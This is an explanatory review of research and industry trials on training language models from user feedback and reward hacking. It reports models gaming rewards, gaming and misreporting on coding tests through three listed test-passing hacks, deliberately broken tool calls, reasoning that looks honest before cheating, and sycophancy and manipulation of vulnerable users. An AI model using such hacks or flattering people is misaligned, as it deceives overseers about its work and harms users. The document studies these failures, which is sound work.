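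In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model partly to earn the heart-shaped "Love" reaction from users of Meta's chatbot. People often used the heart to end a conversation warmly, and when this reward was given too much weight, the model started adding farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, which users rarely like. Filtering its training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to protect refusals.

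### Competing for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether the problem extends beyond chatbots that advise individuals. Models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions of each text, and training favoured the version most of them preferred. The models were told to stay truthful, but harmful or misleading content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across two models and two training methods.

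Most of the absolute changes were small. One method raised the share of a Qwen model's pitches that misrepresented the product from 0.91% to 1.43%, an increase of 57% but only about five more pitches in a thousand. The trained model's win rate against the original was barely above 50%, so the extra misrepresentation came with almost no improvement in performance. The largest relative increase was in social media posts, where Qwen's rate of disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%. A Llama model's rate on the same task fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

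El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions by the Llama model. Participants preferred the trained version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so what the model learned from simulated customers carried over to people. However, the experiment doesn't show that deception persuaded them, because this model's rate of misrepresentation had risen by only 0.3 percentage points, far too little to explain most of its advantage.

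### From faked tests to other misconduct

"Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL", published by Anthropic in November 2025, examined whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tests also starts to misbehave elsewhere. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had demonstrated it earlier that year by training models to write insecure code, after which the models also gave dangerous advice and praised Nazis.

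Anthropic's researchers, MacDiarmid and colleagues, made sure that their model knew how to cheat. In one version, its instructions described the hacks. In the other, it first trained on artificial documents, such as invented news articles and research papers, that discussed them. It then went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, where three hacks worked:

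- returning an object that claims to be equal to everything, so that any comparison with the right answer succeeds
- ending the program with a success code before the tests run
- adding a file that changes the test report to "passed"

Once the model had learned to use the hacks, it also behaved worse in unrelated tests, including tests for sabotage and for pretending to share its developer's aims. Anthropic largely prevented this spread by telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable.

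Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), using open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Most of their models learned to cheat, but this did not consistently lead to other misbehaviour. The table shows misbehaviour rates, in percent, for the Olmo models that had learned about the hacks from documents.

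| Model and run | Open-ended questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, first run | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 65 |
| 7 billion parameters, second run | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 39 |
| 32 billion parameters, first run | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9 | 25 |
| 32 billion parameters, second run | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15 | 15 |

Most of the misconduct came from one test, and two runs of the same model could differ widely. The smaller Olmo model also became somewhat more misaligned when it was trained the same way with the hacks disabled, so cheating alone doesn't explain its high misalignment scores. The larger model became clearly more misaligned than a control trained without the hacks.

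### Planted knowledge and accidental examples

Critics can object that MacDiarmid and colleagues told their model how to hack. Golechha and colleagues answer that documents about reward hacking could easily end up in pretraining data, and may already be there. But they also found that the documents alone made two of their four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues hadn't seen. Some of the misalignment may therefore come from reading about reward hacking rather than from being rewarded for it.

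Cheating seems to spread less into wider misconduct when models find the hacks themselves. In mid-2026, researchers let Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B discover a wide range of hacks in coding tasks, without documents or hints. Both models learned to cheat often, including on some unfamiliar tasks, but showed almost no wider misconduct.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how models can learn about a hack by accident. The models had to reach a target number by arithmetic and could edit both the solution and the program that checked it. The training reward was 1 if the check passed, while a hidden true reward was 1 only if the arithmetic was correct. The researchers could therefore count exactly how often a model cheated by earning the training reward without the true one.

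Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then tried training models on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the check, as developers often do, and about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. After both stages of training, a previously honest Qwen model with 7 billion parameters cheated in 96.3% of attempts when it always chose the most likely token, and in 85.0% when it sampled at random. A Llama model of similar size stayed honest even after training on these solutions.

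Such a small number of examples can matter because reinforcement learning only strengthens what a model already tries. Suppose a model makes a group of eight attempts at a puzzle it can't solve honestly. If it cheats on 1% of attempts, 7.7% of such groups will contain at least one cheat for training to reward. If it cheats on 0.01%, fewer than one group in a thousand will. The examples also determined how the models cheated. The Qwen model rewrote the check, while a smaller model that had discovered cheating on its own changed the target number to one it could reach.

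The habit spread from these puzzles to ordinary programming tasks, where trained models wrote code that worked only for the test cases they could see. How far it spreads seems to depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that after training on some exploits, GPT-OSS models used unfamiliar ones more often whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

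### Telling the model that it may cheat

Anthropic's remedy, inoculation prompting, changes the instructions during training but not the reward. If the instructions permit a hack, the model isn't disobeying when it uses it, so training is less likely to teach the model that it's the sort of system that breaks rules. Developers then leave the permission out when they release the model. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used the method in training its production models.

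The open reproduction couldn't confirm that inoculation works. Golechha and colleagues trained a model under six instructions, and the worst scores on two tests came from versions with inoculation. The rates were low and the uncertainty was large, and in a later discussion they agreed that these results are weak evidence either way.

Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation removed misconduct in ordinary tests, but the misconduct returned when a prompt resembled the training instructions, even if the prompt meant the opposite. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning, as it usually would in reinforcement learning. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they may overstate the problem for reinforcement learning.

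Other common remedies had the same flaw. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. When they asked it to format its answers as Python strings, the rate rose to 25.0%, and it was 22.3% even with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. Code-like prompts could also still bring out misconduct after training on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations.

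*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests labelling training examples with the kind of evaluation used, so that a model can learn how behaviour under weak evaluation relates to what developers want. Its two experiments are deliberately small, so it's too early to prefer this method to inoculation.

### Tests that could find the behaviour

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as a process in which a local shortcut can develop into a general strategy or into behaviour aimed at the evaluator. Developers therefore need different tests for different stages.

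| What the model has learned | Example | A test that could detect it | A test that could miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow trick | Farewells that attract hearts | Compare the reward with an independent measure of quality on the training tasks, and look for phrases or actions that have become more common | A general safety test, which may never give the model an opportunity to use the trick |
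| A habit that spreads | Faking test results in new programming tasks | Use new tasks with different loopholes, as well as tests of unrelated misconduct | The original task with its loophole closed |
| Behaviour that depends on who is asking | Encouraging only gullible users to gamble | Change one detail about the user or the format, and compare the answers | An average over typical users or standard questions |

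Behaviour that depends on the user is the hardest to find. If a model harms only 2% of users, a random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including none of them, and a developer needs to sample 149 to reduce that chance to 5%. Even if the sample includes some of them, the average rate of harm would be only about 2%. Williams and colleagues' therapy model, trained with such users making up 2% of the total, scored about the same as the original on standard tests of flattery and toxicity. Testing pairs of users who differ in one detail works better, but only if the developer guesses the right detail. Few people would think of a favourite colour, so the developer should also examine training conversations in which users gave unusually high ratings.

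Automatic detectors can narrow the search. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) collected 619,600 replies from 15 models whose instructions included a commercial goal. Twelve of the models pushed the goal harder on customers who mentioned distress or money trouble. This behaviour came from instructions, not rewards, but it shows that the ability to target people isn't limited to the small models of 2024. Trained detectors distinguished exploitative sales pressure from other sales pressure with 83% accuracy when given the customer's message, while general-purpose language models reached at most 62%.

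At 83% accuracy, the detector would still raise many false alarms. If 1% of a system's sales messages were exploitative, and the detector were equally accurate on exploitative and harmless messages, fewer than 5% of its warnings would be correct. The detector also became less reliable on kinds of vulnerability it hadn't been trained on.

Reading a model's reasoning is not a safe way to check for unwanted behaviour. Williams and colleagues' models usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, some models reasoned as if they were solving the problem honestly and then cheated anyway. This was more common with a KL penalty, which is meant to keep a model close to its starting point. The penalty may therefore also make cheating harder to see, though the comparison covered only a few runs.

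None of these methods measures whether manipulation succeeds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures both how often a model attempts manipulation and, separately, whether it works. People in Britain, the United States and India talked to a model about public policy, money or health, and the researchers recorded changes in their beliefs and in decisions with real stakes. Repeating such a trial before and after an update could show whether training had made an agent more manipulative, but this would hardly be practical before every release if a new checkpoint appears every five hours.

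## Controlled trials on products in use

A company can test how training on people's reactions changes a product by giving the new version to some users, leaving others with the old one and comparing the results. Cursor, Meta and Lyft have reported such comparisons, and health researchers have run trials of apps that adapt their messages to each person. Most of these systems improved on at least one measure, but that measure was often the reward itself or something closely related to it.

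### A/B tests

In an A/B test, software randomly gives each user one of two versions of a product. The two groups of users are then alike on average, so a difference between their results that is too large to be chance must come from the versions.

Suppose programmers keep 50% of a coding assistant's edits, and a new version raises this to 51%. A trial needs about 39,000 edits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, at which one in twenty comparisons of identical versions would show a false difference. Detecting an improvement of 0.1 percentage points takes a hundred times as many edits, or nearly 4 million per group. Real trials need even more, because edits for the same programmer tend to be kept or rejected together.

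Live training improves a model in small steps, so even a large company may be unable to tell whether the latest checkpoint is better than the one from five hours earlier. It can instead compare a frozen version with one that keeps training. With an update every five hours, a two-week trial would cover 67 checkpoints, and the average result might not match how any of them performs. A harmful change in the last two days would barely affect that average.

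### Two versions that share their data

An ordinary A/B test assumes that the version one group uses has no effect on the other group. This assumption fails when both versions train on the same pool of data. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) gives the example of a video service whose new version shows more long videos. The pool then contains more long videos. This changes both versions' estimates of what people will watch to the end, and therefore the recommendations in both groups.

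Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, describe a field experiment on a real platform where this happened. The new version recommended more recent content, and people in the other group also started to consume more recent content, although nobody had changed their algorithm. The experiment assigned whole countries to one version or the other, so friends in different groups were unlikely to be influencing each other.

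Sharing data between versions can even make the worse one win. Suppose programmers accept 40% of short suggestions and 60% of long ones. Version A always makes whichever kind has had the higher acceptance rate so far. If programmers happen to reject its first few long suggestions, it makes only short ones and, on its own, stays at 40%. Version B does the same but picks at random a tenth of the time. Those random picks show that long suggestions do better, and it averages 59%. If both train on the pooled data, version A learns about long suggestions from version B's experiments, reaches 60% and wins the test by a point. If the company then gave version A to everybody, it would lose the exploration that produced this result.

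Li and colleagues prove a general form of this for several standard algorithms. The test tends to pick the wrong algorithm when the worse one explores too little, but it still picks the right one when the worse algorithm explores too much. They also suggest checking the result by moving users to the apparent winner in stages, as companies do when they release software. If overall results get worse as the winner's share of users grows, the test probably picked the wrong algorithm.

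Keeping each group's data separate removes the problem. *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System* (2023) describes a two-phase trial. In the second phase, each group gets a model trained only on its own users' data. But each model then learns from less data, and the company has to train and store two large networks for every trial.

### Switchback tests and Lyft's drivers

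Users sometimes affect each other directly, regardless of what data the model is trained on. If a ride-hailing company tried a better matching algorithm on half its riders, the algorithm would leave drivers in more useful places, and the other half would get faster pickups too. A switchback test avoids this spillover between groups by giving everyone in a city the same version and alternating between versions over time.

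Lyft used this design in 2021. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's first matching algorithm to learn in real time. Every few seconds, Lyft gathers the waiting riders and available drivers and picks the set of matches with the highest total value. The new algorithm counts both the trip's fare and how much the driver can expect to earn afterwards from where the trip ends.

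That expectation, *V*, depends on place and time, and the algorithm adjusts it after every trip. Leaving out a small discount for the time a trip takes, the rule is

*V* ← *V* + *α* · (fare + *V*′ − *V*),

where *V*′ is the expectation at the destination and *α* sets how fast the algorithm learns. Suppose a driver in Oakland at 7 a.m. can expect to earn $225 that day, and takes a $45 trip to a part of San Francisco where the expectation is $200. The trip was worth $245, which is $20 more than expected. With *α* = 0.1, the estimate for Oakland rises to $227. In Miami, the estimates climbed above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when drivers were scarce, and came back down a few days later. Lyft avoided neural networks here because it considered them too opaque for such a critical system.

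A simplified version of the trial's schedule divides the week into one-hour blocks and groups them in pairs. One hour in each pair is randomly assigned the new algorithm, and the order is reversed the following week, so that both algorithms run in the same hour of a Monday morning, for example. Each region has its own schedule. Lyft discarded the data around every switch because the previous algorithm still affected where drivers were.

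One-hour blocks were too short because most measures took two to three hours to settle after the new algorithm came on. Lyft needed blocks of more than four hours. A week contains 168 one-hour blocks but only 33 five-hour blocks, so the trial had to run for a month. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) examines the same carryover in a simulator built on New York taxi records, where one dispatch decision can keep affecting nearby drivers long after a switch.

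A learning algorithm also carries over what it has learned. If the company resets the algorithm at every switch, the trial measures only how it performs when it has just started learning. If the company keeps the estimates, they may be out of date when the algorithm comes back on, or they may reflect trips that the old algorithm arranged. Slow effects on people are also a problem. Li and colleagues give the example of a shopper who sees a recommendation from one version and buys the product after the switch, so the sale counts toward the wrong version.

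In Lyft's trial, the share of requests for which it could find no driver fell by 13%. Riders cancelled 3% less often, and the share of rides with five stars rose by 1%. Lyft then released the algorithm in all its regions and used its own model to estimate the additional revenue at more than $30 million a year. Azagirre and colleagues, most of whom worked at Lyft, give no margins of error. Still, the algorithm's reward was drivers' earnings, so the improvements in riders' cancellations and ratings suggest that it wasn't simply inflating its reward.

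### Fewer suggestions from Cursor Tab

Cursor's trials bear more directly on language models that keep learning. In September 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported results for Tab, Cursor's model for suggesting a programmer's next edit. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and each round of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours, so Cursor could go through 12 to 16 checkpoints a day.

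The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, but programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

The size of that gain depends on the old acceptance rate, which Cursor doesn't report. If it was 30%, programmers accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model and rejected 70. The new model would make 79 suggestions, of which programmers would accept about 30 and reject about 49. With the simplified reward that puts the threshold at 25%, the total reward rises from 5 to 10.6. It more than doubles even though programmers accept almost the same number of suggestions, which is a good reason not to treat a rising reward as a measure of how much more useful a product has become.

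Some of the suggestions that Tab still made had probably improved too. If a perfect filter had removed 21 of every 100 suggestions, all of which programmers would have rejected, the acceptance rate would have risen by 1/0.79 − 1, or 26.6%. Tab's rate rose slightly more than that, even though no real filter is perfect.

It is harder to tell how much of this came from live training. Cursor doesn't describe how it compared the models, how long the comparison lasted or how large the error might be. If it compared one month with the next, a change in who used the product could have contributed. Acceptance was also the basis for the reward, and programmers can accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later.

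### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer learns mainly in simulated coding sessions. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues explained that the company had added live training because a simulator can reproduce a programmer's computer quite well, but not the programmer's behavior.

Each cycle of about five hours starts with billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current checkpoint. Cursor's software turns their reactions into rewards and updates all the weights. The company then tests the new checkpoint and releases it only if it finds no significant decline. One test, CursorBench, uses tasks from the company's own engineers. According to Cursor, the median task changes 181 lines of code, against 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks, and its instructions are much shorter and vaguer. Such tests can reveal a loss of coding skill before release, but they may miss a new habit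 in how the model interacts with customers.

Cursor reported these results from an A/B test on Composer 1.5 in Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The random assignment makes this better evidence than the figures for Tab, but the company doesn't give the trial's sample size, length or margin of error. The improvements may also be connected, since people who wait 10% less might complain less even if the code is no better. An assistant that attempts only safe edits will have a larger share of them kept, so the first figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many edits each version made.

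Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. The reward did not discourage questions, even as they became more common, and Jackson and colleagues write that the editing rate would have dropped steeply without a correction. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, after which the rate stabilized.

They don't publish the new formula, but a small penalty for asking questions could have this effect. If a kept edit earns +1 and an undone one −1, a penalty of 0.2 per question means the assistant does better to edit than to ask when the edit has more than a 40% chance of being kept, instead of 50%. Too large a penalty would bring back the opposite fault, with the assistant editing before it has understood the request.

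An agent reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards by deliberately producing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Training can make broken calls more likely even when they are discarded and so don't change the weights. Suppose the assistant succeeds at a hard task 30% of the time, with rewards of +1 for success and −1 for failure. A real attempt earns −0.4 on average, so training makes real attempts less likely. Because the probabilities have to add up to 100%, broken calls become more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the example they then earn −1, so a real attempt is the better choice again.

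Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulator, cheating just produces a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object, which alerts developers to the fault. The two repairs support this up to a point. Both faults interfered with programmers' work, and the drop in edits showed up in a metric Cursor was already tracking. Users are much less reliable at reporting faults they can't see or that they like, as OpenAI found when its A/B tests favoured the flattering GPT-4o update.

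The rewards also arrive quickly, since programmers usually reacted within an hour of an edit. That suits a five-hour cycle, but reactions this early don't reflect bugs that surface a week later. Cursor expected agents to take on longer jobs and to get feedback less often, on the finished result. This feedback would be more informative about each job, but the company would have to wait longer for it or train on fewer examples.

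### Advertisements trained on clicks

Meta has published fuller accounts of its trials. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a model that rewrites advertisements. An advertiser writes the ad text, the model offers variations, and the advertiser can choose up to five versions to run.

The researchers based the reward on old advertisements that had run with several texts but the same picture and target audience. They trained a reward model on pairs of texts from the same advertisement to give a higher score to the text with more clicks per view. A simpler reward model that predicted the click rate directly was worse at ranking similar texts. The researchers then trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to write high-scoring text, using PPO with a KL penalty and a length penalty.

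The trial ran for ten weeks in early 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers. Half got the new model, AdLlama, and half got a version trained only to imitate good examples. The click rate was 6.7% higher in the AdLlama group, at roughly 3.3% of views compared with 3.1%. The result is statistically significant (*p* = 0.03), but the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 0.7% to 13%.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8, while the number of advertisements stayed the same. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. But Meta's system favours whichever variation performs best, so having more to choose from could raise the click rate even if the average text were no better. Advertisers in both groups also compete for the same people's attention. If AdLlama's advertisements took some of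 their clicks from the other group's, giving the model to everyone would raise clicks by less than the trial suggests.

Clicks stand in for purchases, which are too rare to train on easily. The trial didn't measure whether the text was accurate, which El and Zou's simulated sales contest gives some reason to check. The model had been through a single round of training on old data, so the trial shows that a reward from real behaviour can work, but not what would happen if the model kept learning from its own advertisements.

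All the researchers worked at Meta at the time, and companies choose which trials to publish. Suppose the training really raised clicks by 3%, with the same uncertainty as in this trial, and a company published only statistically significant improvements. The published figures would then average about 7.5%. Nothing suggests that Meta picked this trial from a larger set, but outsiders can't tell how many trials went unpublished.

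### An assistant trained on hearts

Meta's other trial tested the assistant that learned to add loving farewells when its training put too much weight on users' heart reactions. Only about one answer in a thousand gets a heart. Han and colleagues chose this reaction partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the assistant in the second week. This correlation across users doesn't show that an assistant that gets more hearts will retain more users.

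The researchers trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three, and only the weight of the reward for predicted hearts varied. Users then got one of the three at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts, compared with no weight | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
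|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. For the middle version, the 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues assigned users to the versions but treated each prompt as independent. This matters less for the third version because its improvement is large.

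280 more answers in a million got a heart, while the average helpfulness score fell by 16%. That score comes from a reward model trained on experts' judgements, and users might have disagreed with it. But the two trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and did so again after each further message.

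Such farewells can explain only a small part of the additional hearts. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. If that ratio held in the trial, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by about 2%. Most of the rest probably came from a change in tone, since the answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The increase was greatest in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. The reward model for hearts was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so it did little to reward accuracy.

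The same reward model predicted changes in real hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant that Meta had not trained for hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real hearts. The correlation may be weaker once a model is trained against the score. Meta responded by trying several weights and keeping the one with tolerable side effects. Han and colleagues preferred the middle version, in which they saw no repeated goodbyes, although its answers contained "bye" nearly three times as often as before.

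### Exercise messages that adapt

Health researchers usually publish more about their methods than companies do, and they have tested simpler algorithms that learn during a trial. The largest of these trials, however, came mostly from researchers at Google. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 13,463 users of Google's Fitbit activity trackers to four groups for 60 days. One group received no messages, and the other three received one message a day encouraging them to walk more. The message's topic and time were chosen at random for one group, based on a survey of each person's obstacles to exercise for another, and by a learning algorithm for the last.

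The algorithm chose among six topics and two times of day. Its reward was the change in a person's steps over the next 24 hours, relative to what was normal for them. The researchers retrained it every week on the data from everyone in its group. It still made some choices at random in order to explore.

In the first month, the group with the algorithm gained 296 more steps a day than the group without messages, and 218 more than the group with random ones. In the second month, the advantage over no messages fell to 210 steps but was still statistically significant. The advantage over random messages fell to 147 and was not significant, with an interval from about −15 to 309. None of the four main comparisons the researchers had named for the second month showed a significant difference, and the comparison with no messages wasn't among them. The trial therefore gives some evidence that adaptive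 messages increase walking compared with no messages, and weaker evidence that the learning itself made a lasting difference.

Only 7,711 participants provided enough data for the main analysis, and those who dropped out were not a random sample. A less familiar problem is that ordinary statistics treat each participant as a separate piece of evidence, but one algorithm learned from everybody in the group. A misleading first week could have changed the messages for all 3,403 people. In that respect the trial tested only one learner, and a second run might have produced a different set of habits. Lee and colleagues warn that some of their figures may overstate how certain the result is.

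*Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports a 24-week trial of 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. Daily steps rose by 19% in the group whose text messages came from an algorithm, by 1.6% in the group sent random messages and by 3.9% in the group sent only a weekly question about mood.

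But the groups started at different levels. According to the researchers' model, the algorithm group went from 3,197 steps to 3,803, and the random-message group from 3,698 to 3,757. Some of the 19% increase may be the algorithm group's step count returning to normal after a low start. The algorithm also sent more messages, skipping the motivational message on 9% of occasions, compared with 24% in the random-message group. Part of its advantage may come from this instead of from choosing better messages.

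Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, tested a similar idea with an outcome further from the reward. Their algorithm chose daily advice to raise people's self-reported mood, rated from 1 to 9, while the trial measured symptoms of depression and anxiety. Among 1,121 adults, depression scores fell by 27% with the algorithm, 23% with random advice and 24% with only the daily mood question. The differences between groups were not significant for either depression or anxiety.

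The algorithm may have had too little data to learn from. It built a separate model for each person, which kept one participant's data from affecting another's messages but left at most 60 ratings per model. It had 19 options to choose from (six kinds of advice at each of three times of day, or no advice), so it could try each about three times.

Without a control group, the falls in symptoms in this trial would have seemed to show that the algorithm worked. The first trial of Oralytics, an app that learns when to remind people to brush their teeth, had no such group. According to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024), its algorithm updated weekly and all 79 participants used it for 70 days. The trial could show that such a system runs reliably, but not that it made people brush better. Trella, Zhang and colleagues planned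 a randomised second phase for spring 2025 (*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, 2024).

### Measuring something other than the reward

A trial that measures only the reward can't detect reward hacking, because a successful hack also raises the reward. The table compares what each system's training rewarded with what its developers or researchers then measured.

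| System | Updates | Reward | Outcomes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Acceptance rate, number of suggestions |
| Composer | About every five hours | Users' reactions, including to edits | Edits that stay, dissatisfied follow-ups, waiting time |
| Meta's advertising text | None during the trial | Predicted clicks | Clicks, number of variations |
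| Meta's assistant | None during the trial | Predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety | Hearts, with separate checks on helpfulness and wording |
| Lyft's matching | In real time | Drivers' earnings | Unavailable drivers, cancellations, ratings, revenue |
| Fitbit messages | Weekly | Steps in the next 24 hours | Steps over a month |
| Messages for people with diabetes | Daily | Steps in the following day | Steps over 24 weeks |
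| Mental health messages | Daily | Reported mood | Symptoms of depression and anxiety |

Steps are a useful outcome even when they are also the reward, because the researchers wanted people to walk more and a message can't easily raise the step count unless they do. A heart or an accepted suggestion is a weaker sign that somebody got what they needed. For a coding assistant, a more independent measure might be how many faults reviewers find in a random sample of kept edits a month later. The reviewers would have to judge the code without knowing which version of the assistant wrote it, and the company would have to keep their verdicts out of the reward.

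Effects that change over time are harder to measure. The Fitbit algorithm's advantage over sending nothing fell by nearly a third between the first month and the second, which a four-week trial would have missed. To detect such changes, a company could keep a small share of users on one frozen checkpoint for six months while everyone else gets the live-trained model. The frozen checkpoint takes in no new data, so the live model can't influence it through training. But those users would miss every improvement during that time, and the comparison would still reveal only the kinds of harm that someone had thought to measure.

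## Incidents and observed changes in released systems

OpenAI A/B tested the April 2025 update to GPT-4o before releasing it to everyone, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Three days after completing the release, the company started to withdraw the update because the model flattered people. Incidents like this involve many real users, unlike most laboratory experiments, but they have no control group, and usually only the developer can see what changed inside the system.

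### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated ChatGPT at the time. For each update, OpenAI used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. Researchers often tested many small adjustments separately, then combined the promising ones in a single model and evaluated it for release.

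The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The new model praised users too much, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

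A small calculation shows how two harmless-looking changes can add up to this. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of *w* and the main reward has the remaining 1 − *w*, the frank answer leads by

0.2(1 − *w*) − 0.4*w* = 0.2 − 0.6*w*.

When a signal that favors flattery has a weight of 0.2, the less flattering answer leads by 0.08. If a second change moves another 0.2 of the weight to another signal that favors flattery equally, the flattering answer leads by 0.04. A developer who tested either change alone would have seen no problem.

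The results of OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers instead, and later called that the wrong decision. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

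The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users' ratings affected the weights through a training run that ended before the release, so this was not live-feedback training. Users' later complaints led people at OpenAI to withdraw the model. A system that kept training on the same ratings might well have become more flattering, since the people in the A/B test had liked the new version. Releasing the update as a separate version also left OpenAI with a recent version to restore.

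OpenAI gives no figures for how much the ratings contributed compared with the other changes. It saw memory make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly. The incident is consistent with the laboratory experiments in which models learned to please users who approved of harmful answers, though those experiments are better evidence of cause. It also shows that a large company's ordinary release process, with an A/B test and expert reviewers, could miss the problem.

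### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Unlike sycophancy, this was not a known risk, and nobody would have thought to test for it. The company first measured the habit in November 2025, when it investigated users' complaints that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. They found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1 came out, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

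With GPT-5.4 the increase was bigger, so OpenAI looked at where the goblins appeared. ChatGPT let people choose a personality for it, and one of these, called Nerdy, came with instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Relative to the number of answers, goblins were therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

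times as common with Nerdy as without it.

The playful instructions explained part of this. To see whether training had also contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers with and without creature words that the model had given to the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets.

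The company applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the context, but mentions of goblins also increased without them, by nearly the same proportion and from a much lower starting point. One would expect this from a network that uses the same weights for every personality.

The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning, because OpenAI reuses some of the answers that models write during reinforcement learning as training examples. When it searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A habit that one model learned from a reward could thus pass to the next model through these examples, even if the reward was no longer in use.

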